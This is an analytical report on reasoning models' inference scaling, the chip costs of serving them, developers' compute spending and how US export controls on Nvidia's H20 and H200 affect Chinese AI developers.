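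On the thinking curve, each doubling of compute adds about 9 points, so going from 50% to 80% takes ten times as much compute. This trend has to flatten before it reaches 100%.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found almost the same slope of score against amount of thinking for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several of OpenAI's model families on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. He also notes that for some combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. The AIME is close to the best case for longer thinking, since every answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong. OpenAI's curves showed that longer thinking could raise scores a lot on such a test, but they compared o1 only with itself.

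### What a smaller training run costs per task

More than a year before o1, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra inference would make up for a smaller training run. It covered five techniques, including repeated attempts and the kind of search that game-playing programs use. The estimates depend heavily on the task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference per task | Training compute it saves |
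|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need particular facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve steps of reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks, where many attempts can run at once | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Extra inference replaces pretraining compute at a similar rate in each row. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord equates ten times more inference with roughly 3 to 10 times more pretraining. How easy it is to check answers mainly affects how far a developer can take this substitution before the gains flatten. For AlphaCode, a programming model from 2022, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that extra inference could reduce training compute by a factor of a thousand or more if submissions were unlimited. When the model could submit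 only ten programs, it had to guess which were best, and the saving stopped at about tenfold for 28 times the inference.

They had little confidence in the last row because they had seen such gains only in programming and formal proofs, and they had extended their curve over twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics test, the gains from more attempts ran out.

Some invented prices illustrate the first row for a business. Suppose a large model costs $200 million to train and 1 cent per task to run, while a smaller one costs $20 million to train and can match it for between 10 cents and $1 per task. The smaller model's developer saves $180 million on training, then pays 9 to 99 cents more for every task. The extra payments cancel the saving after about 180 million tasks at 99 cents each, or 2 billion at 9 cents. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine a service whose 300 million users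 each ask one question a day, which would pass the first figure within a day and the second within a week. A laboratory with 1,000 hard questions would pay at most $990 extra to avoid spending $180 million.

Companies with many customers therefore have a reason to use more compute in training to save compute on inference, by training a small model on far more text than is efficient for training alone. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that using about 16 times as much training compute can cut inference compute roughly fivefold. Developers seem to have done something like this. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models have shrunk by roughly half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

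He also tested the trade-off on public results for recent models. To score 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP generated 111,300 tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts differ by only 14 times. Both figures fall within the 2023 estimate of 10 to 100 times. The gap in inference compute is smaller than the gap in tokens because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. The agreement is only rough, since many of the training figures are estimates and the groups mix models of different ages.

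Ruiloba Portilla wrote this as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement based on compute thresholds. He concludes that such thresholds remain useful. His evidence that longer thinking has limits is still fairly good. In every release period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens.

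His cleanest comparison uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a given proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score by about five times as many points as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks, so longer thinking would often widen the gap there if both developers could afford it.

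### How much of the gain comes from longer output

Ord tried to separate what a reasoning model gains from RL from what it gains by writing more. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. Users can set how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet thinks, so Ord drew a line through its scores at different lengths to estimate its score at the older model's output length. He attributed the gap between the two models at that length to RL and the rest of the gain to longer output.

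| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data and split the credit about evenly between RL and longer output. They estimated that the older model would have needed around ten times as much pretraining to match the newer one's score, with a range from 1 to 100. They attributed all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with thinking mode off to RL, but even then it wrote at least twice as much as the older model, so part of that gain came from length. Ord's correction seems right, although the two splits aren't strictly comparable because his is in test points and theirs is in equivalent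 compute.

RL makes longer output useful, so the table does not imply that a developer can skip RL and let a base model write more. One critic pointed out that if Ord's exchange rate held everywhere, a version of Grok 4 with pretraining but no RL could use 100 times as much inference to match the finished model. That is very hard to believe. The rate comes from comparing models that had already learned to reason.

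The competing account is that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, including many of the long software tasks that METR uses, though it agrees with Ord that these tasks also take long outputs. Ruiloba Portilla's data fit this account, since the number of tokens a model could use before its score peaked generally grew between 2024 and 2026, though it fell slightly on two of his four tests. The models he compared had also improved in other ways, so he can't say how much of the growth was due to RL.

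The two accounts are compatible, and together they mean that a developer short of compute needs compute first for RL and then for generating the tokens.

### One model at several settings

Developers now sell the same model with a choice of effort settings, so users can vary how long it thinks without changing its training. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks, publishes scores and costs for each setting. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, performance typically levels off as thinking time increases.

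In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, which was 13.1 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At medium effort, Sol was still 11.4 points ahead at about a quarter of Fable 5's cost, so going from medium effort to its best result added only 1.7 points. OpenAI also said that two smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna, beat Fable 5 at about a sixteenth of the cost. These figures come from a competitor of Anthropic, but if they are accurate, newer training gave the smaller models an advantage that didn't require more expensive answers.

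ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to play unfamiliar games over many moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's newest flagship under two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

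| Effort setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score and cut the total cost by almost a third. The cost probably fell because a model that thinks harder about each move finishes in fewer moves. If so, the price per token, or even per step, is a poor guide to an agent's total cost. However, Astra did worse at low effort than with no thinking, and it isn't clear why.

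With the second harness, the effort setting hardly mattered because Astra solved nearly everything even at the lowest one. Better memory helped it more than longer thinking did. OpenAI had already found this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that preserving the model's reasoning and compressing its history roughly tripled the score with a sixth of the output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

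Software of this kind takes little compute, so a developer with few chips can build it too. How much it would help a weaker model is less certain, because both results come from models built by very large developers.

### Where a weaker model has caught up

The table below collects the clearest comparisons. In the first three, the weaker model reached the stronger one's score by writing more, but in the last it wrote more and still scored lower.

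| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, at a score of 70% | Trained with about 10^24 FLOP | Trained with about 10^25 FLOP | Matched with 14 times the tokens | Ruiloba Portilla |
| SWE-bench (programming) and GPQA | o3 | GPT-5 | Matched with about 3 times the tokens | Ord |
| FrontierMath, at about 27% | o4-mini, high effort | GPT-5.2, low effort | Matched with about 9 times the tokens, at about 3 times the cost | Epoch AI |
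| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2, maximum effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Not matched | Artificial Analysis (2026) |

All of the matches are on mathematics, science or programming questions that a program can mark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a weaker model at high effort matched a stronger one at low effort. When both models run at full effort, the weaker one has no more thinking time to add. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, a mix of tests run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both used more tokens and scored lower.

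A developer with less training compute can therefore use more inference compute to reproduce much of what a better-trained model does with little. It can't expect to reproduce that model's best work, except perhaps on problems where it can check thousands of attempts. GLM-5.2's need for more tokens also matters for a country with few chips, because weaker models need more inference compute to produce work of the same quality.

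### How long the higher bill lasts

The extra cost of longer thinking falls over time. Epoch AI estimated in a February 2026 article that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In the FrontierMath comparison, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If costs fall 5 to 10 times a year, a task that needs 100 times as much inference as users are willing to pay for would become affordable in two to three years.

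The fall comes from distilling large models into small ones, training models to reason more concisely, running the same model with less computing, and using newer chips that cost less per operation. Most of these savings come from further training and engineering, so they don't help a developer that stops improving its models. Epoch AI also expects distillation to have limits, because models below some size probably can't be capable agents and distilled models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are.

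Other estimates of the rate vary too much for any to deserve much confidence. Another analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. Ruiloba Portilla calculates a median 73-fold fall per year in the cost of running the Intelligence Index. A different average of the same data gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without the lowest score level, where o1's very high cost distorts the trend. A lower figure such as Epoch AI's is safer because it is based partly on the cost of a concrete task.

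Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that companies were spending more on AI in early 2026 even as tokens became cheaper, because they were using so many more of them. When a capability becomes cheap, users move on to harder tasks that are still expensive, so inference costs stay high at the frontier even as they fall for any particular task.

Ord doubts that users will pay for much more inference per question. Many people pay about $20 a month for AI, or less than $1 a day, and he thinks ordinary users would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future. A thousandfold increase in inference, which he estimates is worth about one GPT generation, would cost them nearly $1,000 a day. On his figures, inference per question can rise about tenfold, after which it can grow only as fast as efficiency improves, or about threefold a year. His critics reply that longer thinking lets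 models do longer tasks, and that people will pay more for those. Both are probably right about different customers, since a company might pay $50 for work that saves an engineer a day, but almost nobody would pay that for a better answer to an everyday question.

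## How much compute it takes to serve reasoning models

Price limits how much long thinking customers will buy, but a developer can sell only what its chips can produce. The number of chips it needs depends on how many users it has, how often they ask, how long the answers are and how fast each chip writes:

chips = (users × requests per user per day × tokens per answer) ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per chip)

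The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, so the formula gives a daily average. A developer needs extra chips for the busiest hours. The model also uses chip time to process each question, with any earlier conversation or attached documents, before it starts writing.

### One day of serving V3 and R1

DeepSeek published figures on serving V3 and R1 for the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, less than six weeks after it released R1. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. In those 24 hours, the two models together processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, slightly fewer than the 2,048 that DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3.

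If 16.8 million people each asked ten questions in a day and received 1,000-token answers, the answers would total 168 billion tokens, the figure in the formula. The user numbers are invented, but the total is DeepSeek's. It averages 1.94 million tokens a second. A server assigned to writing produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip, so writing took about 1,051 chips. A server assigned to reading processed about 73,700 tokens a second, so reading took about 764 chips. The sum, 1,815 chips, almost exactly matches the reported average.

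Reading a token takes less compute than writing one because the model can process a whole question at once. DeepSeek also saved compute by reusing stored results for the 56.3% of input that repeated text from earlier requests.

The table shows what would happen to the fleet if every answer became ten times as long and nothing else changed.

| | DeepSeek's day | Answers ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
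| Chips reading | 764 | 764 |
| Chips writing | 1,051 | 10,510 |
| All chips | 1,815 | 11,274 |
| Daily cost at $2 per chip-hour | $87,000 | $541,000 |

The fleet grows about sixfold instead of tenfold because the questions stay the same length. DeepSeek used 278 servers at peak, 23% more than its average, so the longer answers would need about 13,800 chips at peak. DeepSeek's total presumably already includes R1's chains of thought, so the table shows the effect of even longer thinking, not of moving from V3 to R1. A tenfold increase in answer length is plausible because R1-Zero's average attempt grew 18-fold during RL.

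At the measured rate, DeepSeek spent as much on serving every 3.4 days as the $294,000 it reported for training R1 on top of V3. Every 67 days, it spent as much on serving as on training V3 and R1 combined. With answers ten times as long, those periods would shrink to 13 hours and 11 days. DeepSeek used the same chip and assumed rental price for all these figures, so the comparison holds in chip-hours as well as dollars.

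DeepSeek moves idle serving chips to research and training at night. The gap between its peak and average use was about 51 servers, or roughly 9,800 chip-hours a day. R1's reported 147,000 chip-hours would fit into 15 days of that spare capacity, although the chips are free for only a few hours at a time.

DeepSeek reported its own performance, but others have come close to reproducing it. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test with open-source software on 96 H100s. Each eight-chip server read 52,300 tokens a second and wrote 22,300 with 2,000-token prompts. DeepSeek claimed faster reading, but its figure includes input tokens whose results were already stored. The test servers wrote faster than DeepSeek's, which isn't surprising because a benchmark with short texts is easier than live traffic.

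Serving R1 was cheap for DeepSeek. By its own figures, it spent about $0.30 to generate a million output tokens, and R1's price was $2.19. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* reports that one day's tokens would have earned $562,027 at R1's full price, against a cost of $87,072. Baptista's *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* notes DeepSeek's warning that it actually earned much less, because V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and developers got discounts at night. Still, with that margin, a developer that turns customers away is more likely to be short of chips than of money to run them.

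### Why memory limits output

A chip's arithmetic speed matters less for generating text than one might expect. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter requires a multiplication and an addition, for a total of about 74 billion operations. An H800 can do about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision DeepSeek mostly uses, enough for some 20,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek's chips each generated 1,850 a second, or about 9% of that. ChinaTalk similarly reports that chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text and 30% to 50% in training.

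The chip spends much of the remaining time waiting for its memory to deliver the parameters, which it must read again for every token. An H100's memory delivers about 3.4 trillion bytes a second, so at one byte per parameter it can supply the 37 billion parameters about 92 times a second. A chip working on one answer at a time could therefore write at most about 92 tokens a second.

DeepSeek did 20 times better by batching, or fetching the parameters once and using them to generate the next token for many users. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so each chip generating output was in effect working on about 88 answers at once.

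The length of the answers limits how many the chips can process at once. For each answer in progress, the chips store a cache of intermediate results for every token so far, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again. They read the entire cache each time they write a token. A longer answer has a larger cache, which takes longer to read and leaves room for fewer other answers.

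On the day DeepSeek reported, the cache covered 4,989 tokens on average. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, as in the example, making them ten times as long would raise that to about 9,500. If the caches already filled the available memory, each chip could then work on only about half as many answers, and the fleet would have to grow about 11-fold instead of sixfold. The real increase is probably somewhere in between. ChinaTalk says one of DeepSeek's techniques shrinks the cache by more than 90%, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), the company's own paper on hardware, still lists memory capacity among the critical limits.

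Agents make the cache even more important. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* describes a test that replays real coding sessions, in which the text grows with every turn and most of each request comes from the cache. Performance depends on the chips, where the operator stores the caches, and how quickly it can move them between servers.

Developers can also trade speed for volume. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200* compares R1's performance on two successive generations of Nvidia chips. The figures are tokens per second per chip, interpolated from benchmark runs with questions and answers of about 1,000 tokens each.

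| Speed each user gets | H200 | B200 (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 tokens a second | 422 | 2,701 |
| 98 tokens a second | 152 | 521 |
| 136 tokens a second | 40 | 255 |

Raising the speed for each user from 59 to 98 tokens a second cuts the B200's total output to a fifth. A developer short of chips can therefore serve many more people by generating each person's response more slowly.

The table is also evidence against ChinaTalk's estimate that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance, since the older chip delivered 16% to 29%. ChinaTalk did expect newer chips to keep a large advantage on short texts like these and a smaller one on long texts, where memory is the main limit. But a country that relies on older chips to answer ordinary questions may need several times as many as it would current ones.

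SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens a second for the H200 at a similar speed per user, more than double the number in the table. But that count includes the tokens the chip read as well as those it generated, and the test used questions eight times as long as the answers.

Mixture-of-experts models such as V3 are cheap to run only when they serve many users at once. Each token uses only 8 of V3's 256 specialised blocks per layer, but different users' tokens use different blocks. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that with many requests at once, a system may have to load nearly all 671 billion parameters, and memory bandwidth then limits its speed unless each block has many tokens to process. To avoid this, DeepSeek spreads one copy of the model over 144 chips when generating output, so that each chip holds only two blocks per layer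 and uses them for many users. It uses groups of 32 chips to read prompts.

Scattered chips are well suited to serving a large model like V3 only if each site has enough of them. A site with a few hundred well-linked chips, far fewer than pretraining takes, can serve V3 efficiently. A site with eight H100s can't hold the model's parameters, which need about 670 gigabytes of memory, because the chips have 640 gigabytes in total.

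The speed of a given chip also changes as engineers improve the software. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement within 26 days of the release of DeepSeek's V4. A gain that large mostly shows how poorly the model ran at first, but it means an estimate of a country's serving capacity based on its chip count could be badly wrong.

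### How developers divide spending between research and serving

OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute that year at about $5 billion. Inference was about a quarter of the combined spending. In 2025 the split between inference and R&D was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also relies on reported figures. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.7 million that year, so R&D compute still grew substantially even though its share of the fleet fell. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

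Anthropic's figures are better because it had to disclose its costs when it applied to list its shares in autumn 2026, and they show the opposite trend. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated the second and third rows from the filing.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
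| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute that went to paying customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%, even though revenue grew 14-fold. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives the same revenue and total compute bill. Cheaper serving explains part of the fall. But Anthropic also said that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, so it could have sold more if it had given customers more chips. It runs all its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split.

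The shortage seems to have continued. Sacra, an investment research company, reports that Anthropic's compute bill reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that Anthropic blamed lower margins mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. That figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the filing, in which Anthropic says it buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has booked.

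Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put MiniMax's spending at $141 million for the year to September 2025 and Zhipu's at $216 million for the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent 23 to 35 times as much in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute, 12.3% of Zhipu's and 9.6% of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is uncertain because it includes a guess about a video model, and it falls to about 12% without that guess.

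Denain and Wu didn't estimate what the two companies spent on serving, but MiniMax's revenue gives a rough idea of its spending. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) puts that revenue at 539 million yuan in 2025, or about $75 million. Unless MiniMax served its paying customers at a steep loss, it spent well under $141 million on serving them. It also had to serve its free users. MiniMax reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom at most about 1.8 million paid.

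At all four companies, serving takes half the compute or less. That share may understate demand, because a developer short of chips can limit what customers get to keep its researchers supplied. Both Anthropic and DeepSeek seem to have done so.

### Slow service in China in 2025

In July 2025, Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters that did very well on benchmarks. A few days later it posted on X that it had heard feedback that "Kimi K2 is SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". Mint reported that slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common at Chinese AI companies. It also cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek had delayed its next model to avoid similar problems.

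K2's size and a sudden rush of users were enough to cause this. That version of K2 wasn't a reasoning model, so long chains of thought weren't involved. Mint blamed the chip restrictions, particularly the loss that April of Nvidia's H20, which Chinese companies had preferred for inference. It judged that the best-funded Chinese laboratories were still starting training runs similar in size to those of their Western peers, and that the bottleneck was chips for inference.

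The shortage didn't affect everyone equally. Alibaba has a large cloud business, and the reasoning model it released that month was about a quarter of K2's size. Chinese companies also weren't the only ones with slow service. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek Debrief* that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had slowed by 40% since its launch, to just over 45 tokens a second, because the company was batching more requests to cope with demand. DeepSeek's service ran at about 25 tokens a second. High demand therefore caused some of the slowness that looked like an effect of export controls, though American companies could order more chips and Chinese ones often couldn't.

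Zhou and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's service was slow largely by choice, because it batched requests at extremely high rates to keep as many chips as possible for research. Users waited many seconds for the first token, and the model could handle only 64,000 tokens of text at a time, one of the smallest limits among major providers. Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much to run the same model but started answering 25 seconds sooner. The size of DeepSeek's fleet supports their argument. If the disputed estimate of 50,000 Nvidia chips for DeepSeek and its parent is roughly right, the 1,814 that served V3 and R1 were less than 4% of the total.

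Demand has grown since. MiniMax said in mid-2026 that it had more than a million business and developer customers, five times as many as six months earlier, according to China Daily. Unless software improvements and newer chips offset growth on that scale, the service gets slower, more expensive or both.

### Letting foreign hosts serve the model

A developer that publishes its model's weights can leave much of the serving to others. Mint thinks scarce chips help explain why Chinese companies publish so many open-weight models. Even if DeepSeek can't easily get Nvidia's best chips, an American hosting company can get them and run DeepSeek's model for anyone who pays.

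Zhou and colleagues report that use of V3 and R1 on third-party hosts rose nearly 20-fold in the months after R1's release, while DeepSeek's own share of the total fell every month. Traffic to DeepSeek's website also fell. Their data come partly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and they warn that such sources track Chinese use poorly. Hosts were probably interested because they had plenty of room to compete with DeepSeek on price. The LMSYS test put the cost of generating a million tokens at $0.20, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for V3.

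The developer loses revenue when another company hosts its model, since the host usually keeps the fee. Based on the February 2025 figures, DeepSeek gave up a margin of up to $1.89 for every million R1 tokens that someone else generated. Not all of that counts as a loss, because DeepSeek either lacked the chips to generate those tokens itself or didn't want to use them for that. The larger loss may come later, because customers who have built their software around a foreign host may not switch when the developer has capacity to sell.

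The host, not the developer, also keeps the record of what people ask, where the model fails and how they correct it. This helps a company that sells to foreign businesses, because some of them would probably refuse to send their data to China.

Releasing open weights does little to meet demand inside China. Chinese hosts face the same chip controls as the developer, although companies with idle chips can use them to run the models. Open weights mainly bring developers foreign users and influence. They do less to help Chinese firms and public bodies run AI agents at scale, which matters more than foreign reach if the concern is how widely a country can use AI.

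### Whether poor service slows later models

Serving customers brings in money for the next model as well as data to learn from. Anthropic can now pay for its research compute out of sales. In the first half of 2025, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving paying customers by only about $0.14 billion, while it spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. A year later, it had $13.9 billion left after serving costs, more than twice what it needed for the same kinds of compute, though some of that money goes to marketing and partners. It has also signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of additional compute. MiniMax's entire 2025 revenue, by contrast, was about half its R&D compute bill.

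This matters less for a company with a rich parent. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that its constraint was chips rather than money, and Alibaba can pay for research from its other businesses. For such a company, better service might slow research in the short term, because chips used to answer questions are unavailable for experiments. DeepSeek acted as if it believed this, and it also kept improving R1 through more RL after release, even as its share of users fell.

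Independent laboratories such as Moonshot and MiniMax are more exposed because they have to persuade investors to cover the gap between revenue and research costs. Their income also depends on customers who can easily switch providers if the service is slow. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless judged in mid-2025 that export controls had greatly limited China's ability to run models at scale but had limited its ability to train useful ones less, citing new models from Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Rednote. That was only a few months after R1, and lost income would take longer to affect model quality.

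The value of user data is harder to judge. RL on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers doesn't need customers. User feedback is probably more useful for long office tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the work was good until someone uses it. Distillation can partly replace that feedback. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Anthropic competes with all three, and there is no independent confirmation of the number. If the number is right, a company can get plenty of good answers without serving many people, but it still doesn't see what its own users tried to do and where its model failed.

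## Whether export controls reach the chips that train and serve reasoning models

The slow Chinese services of mid-2025 followed a change in US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip. The US government had allowed its sale to China, blocked it in April 2025, and said three months later that sales could resume. The export controls of 2022 and 2023 were aimed mainly at chips suited to training, while the H20 is poor for training but good for running models.

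### How the H20 stayed within the limits

The 2023 test was based on arithmetic speed and chip area. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. That is more than three times the level at which the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence. Sellers of somewhat weaker chips had to notify the bureau, in most cases if the TPP was 2,400 or more. Nvidia clearly designed the H20 around these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and its performance density is also just below the notification limit.

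Neither measure takes account of memory, where the H20 is better than the H100.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Memory speed (trillion bytes a second) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Memory per chip (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory in an eight-chip server (gigabytes) | 768 | 640 | 1,128 |

A server with eight H20s can hold all 670 gigabytes of V3's parameters, while one with eight H100s cannot. The H20 also has faster memory than the H100, which is why IFP rated it higher for inference.

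The H20's arithmetic capacity limits that advantage. V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, so an H20 could generate at most about 4,000 tokens a second even if memory never slowed it down. DeepSeek's H800s each generated about 1,850. To match them, an H20 would have to use nearly half its arithmetic capacity, which chips rarely manage when generating text. Processing prompts is even more demanding. Excluding tokens whose results were already stored, each chip DeepSeek used for this processed about 4,000 tokens a second, which is the H20's theoretical maximum. The H20 is therefore best at generating long answers for a modest number of users at once, and a developer would do better to process the prompts on other chips.

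### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern that dates from the 2022 rule. But the new criteria covered chips that were good at inference.

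Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. At a reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is roughly 300,000 to 380,000 chips. DeepSeek used less than 1/160 as many to serve V3 and R1 in February 2025.

In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences after all, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Supporters of the reversal, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, argued that Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips stay dependent on American technology. They also argued that a ban would give Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, a protected market and the income to improve its products.

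This argument depends on whether Huawei can make more chips when it has more customers. If it can, each H20 that Washington blocks may lead to the sale of a Chinese chip, and the ban does little to reduce China's compute. If Huawei is already selling everything its factories can produce, each H20 sold to China adds to the country's total compute. The slow services of summer 2025 suggest that Chinese companies couldn't quickly replace the H20s they had lost, which favours the ban, at least in the short run. The case for selling is stronger over several years, because a ban guarantees Chinese manufacturers a market and so gives them a reason to expand.

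The Chinese government seems to have agreed that importing chips would hold back its own chip industry. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP and faster memory, so it is useful for both pretraining and inference. Supporters again argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Opponents could now object that a chip well above the 2023 limits would help China train models as well as run them.

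The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalized the change, moving certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so by then the bureau was considering memory speed as well as processing power.

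The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships for use in the United States. China could therefore receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip. A seller also has to show that the exports won't take manufacturing capacity from American customers, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

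Press reports in January 2026 described Chinese customs officials telling shippers that H200s weren't permitted, although Beijing later gave some large companies conditional approval. Nvidia told investors in February that Washington had approved small amounts but that it had earned nothing from them yet. Few H200s had reached China by July, so the controversial decision to loosen the controls had added little to China's compute, mostly because Beijing had again obstructed imports.

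### Where Chinese developers get their compute

Chinese developers have other sources of chips. They bought large numbers of H800s and H20s while these were legal, they can buy chips made in China, and they use smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

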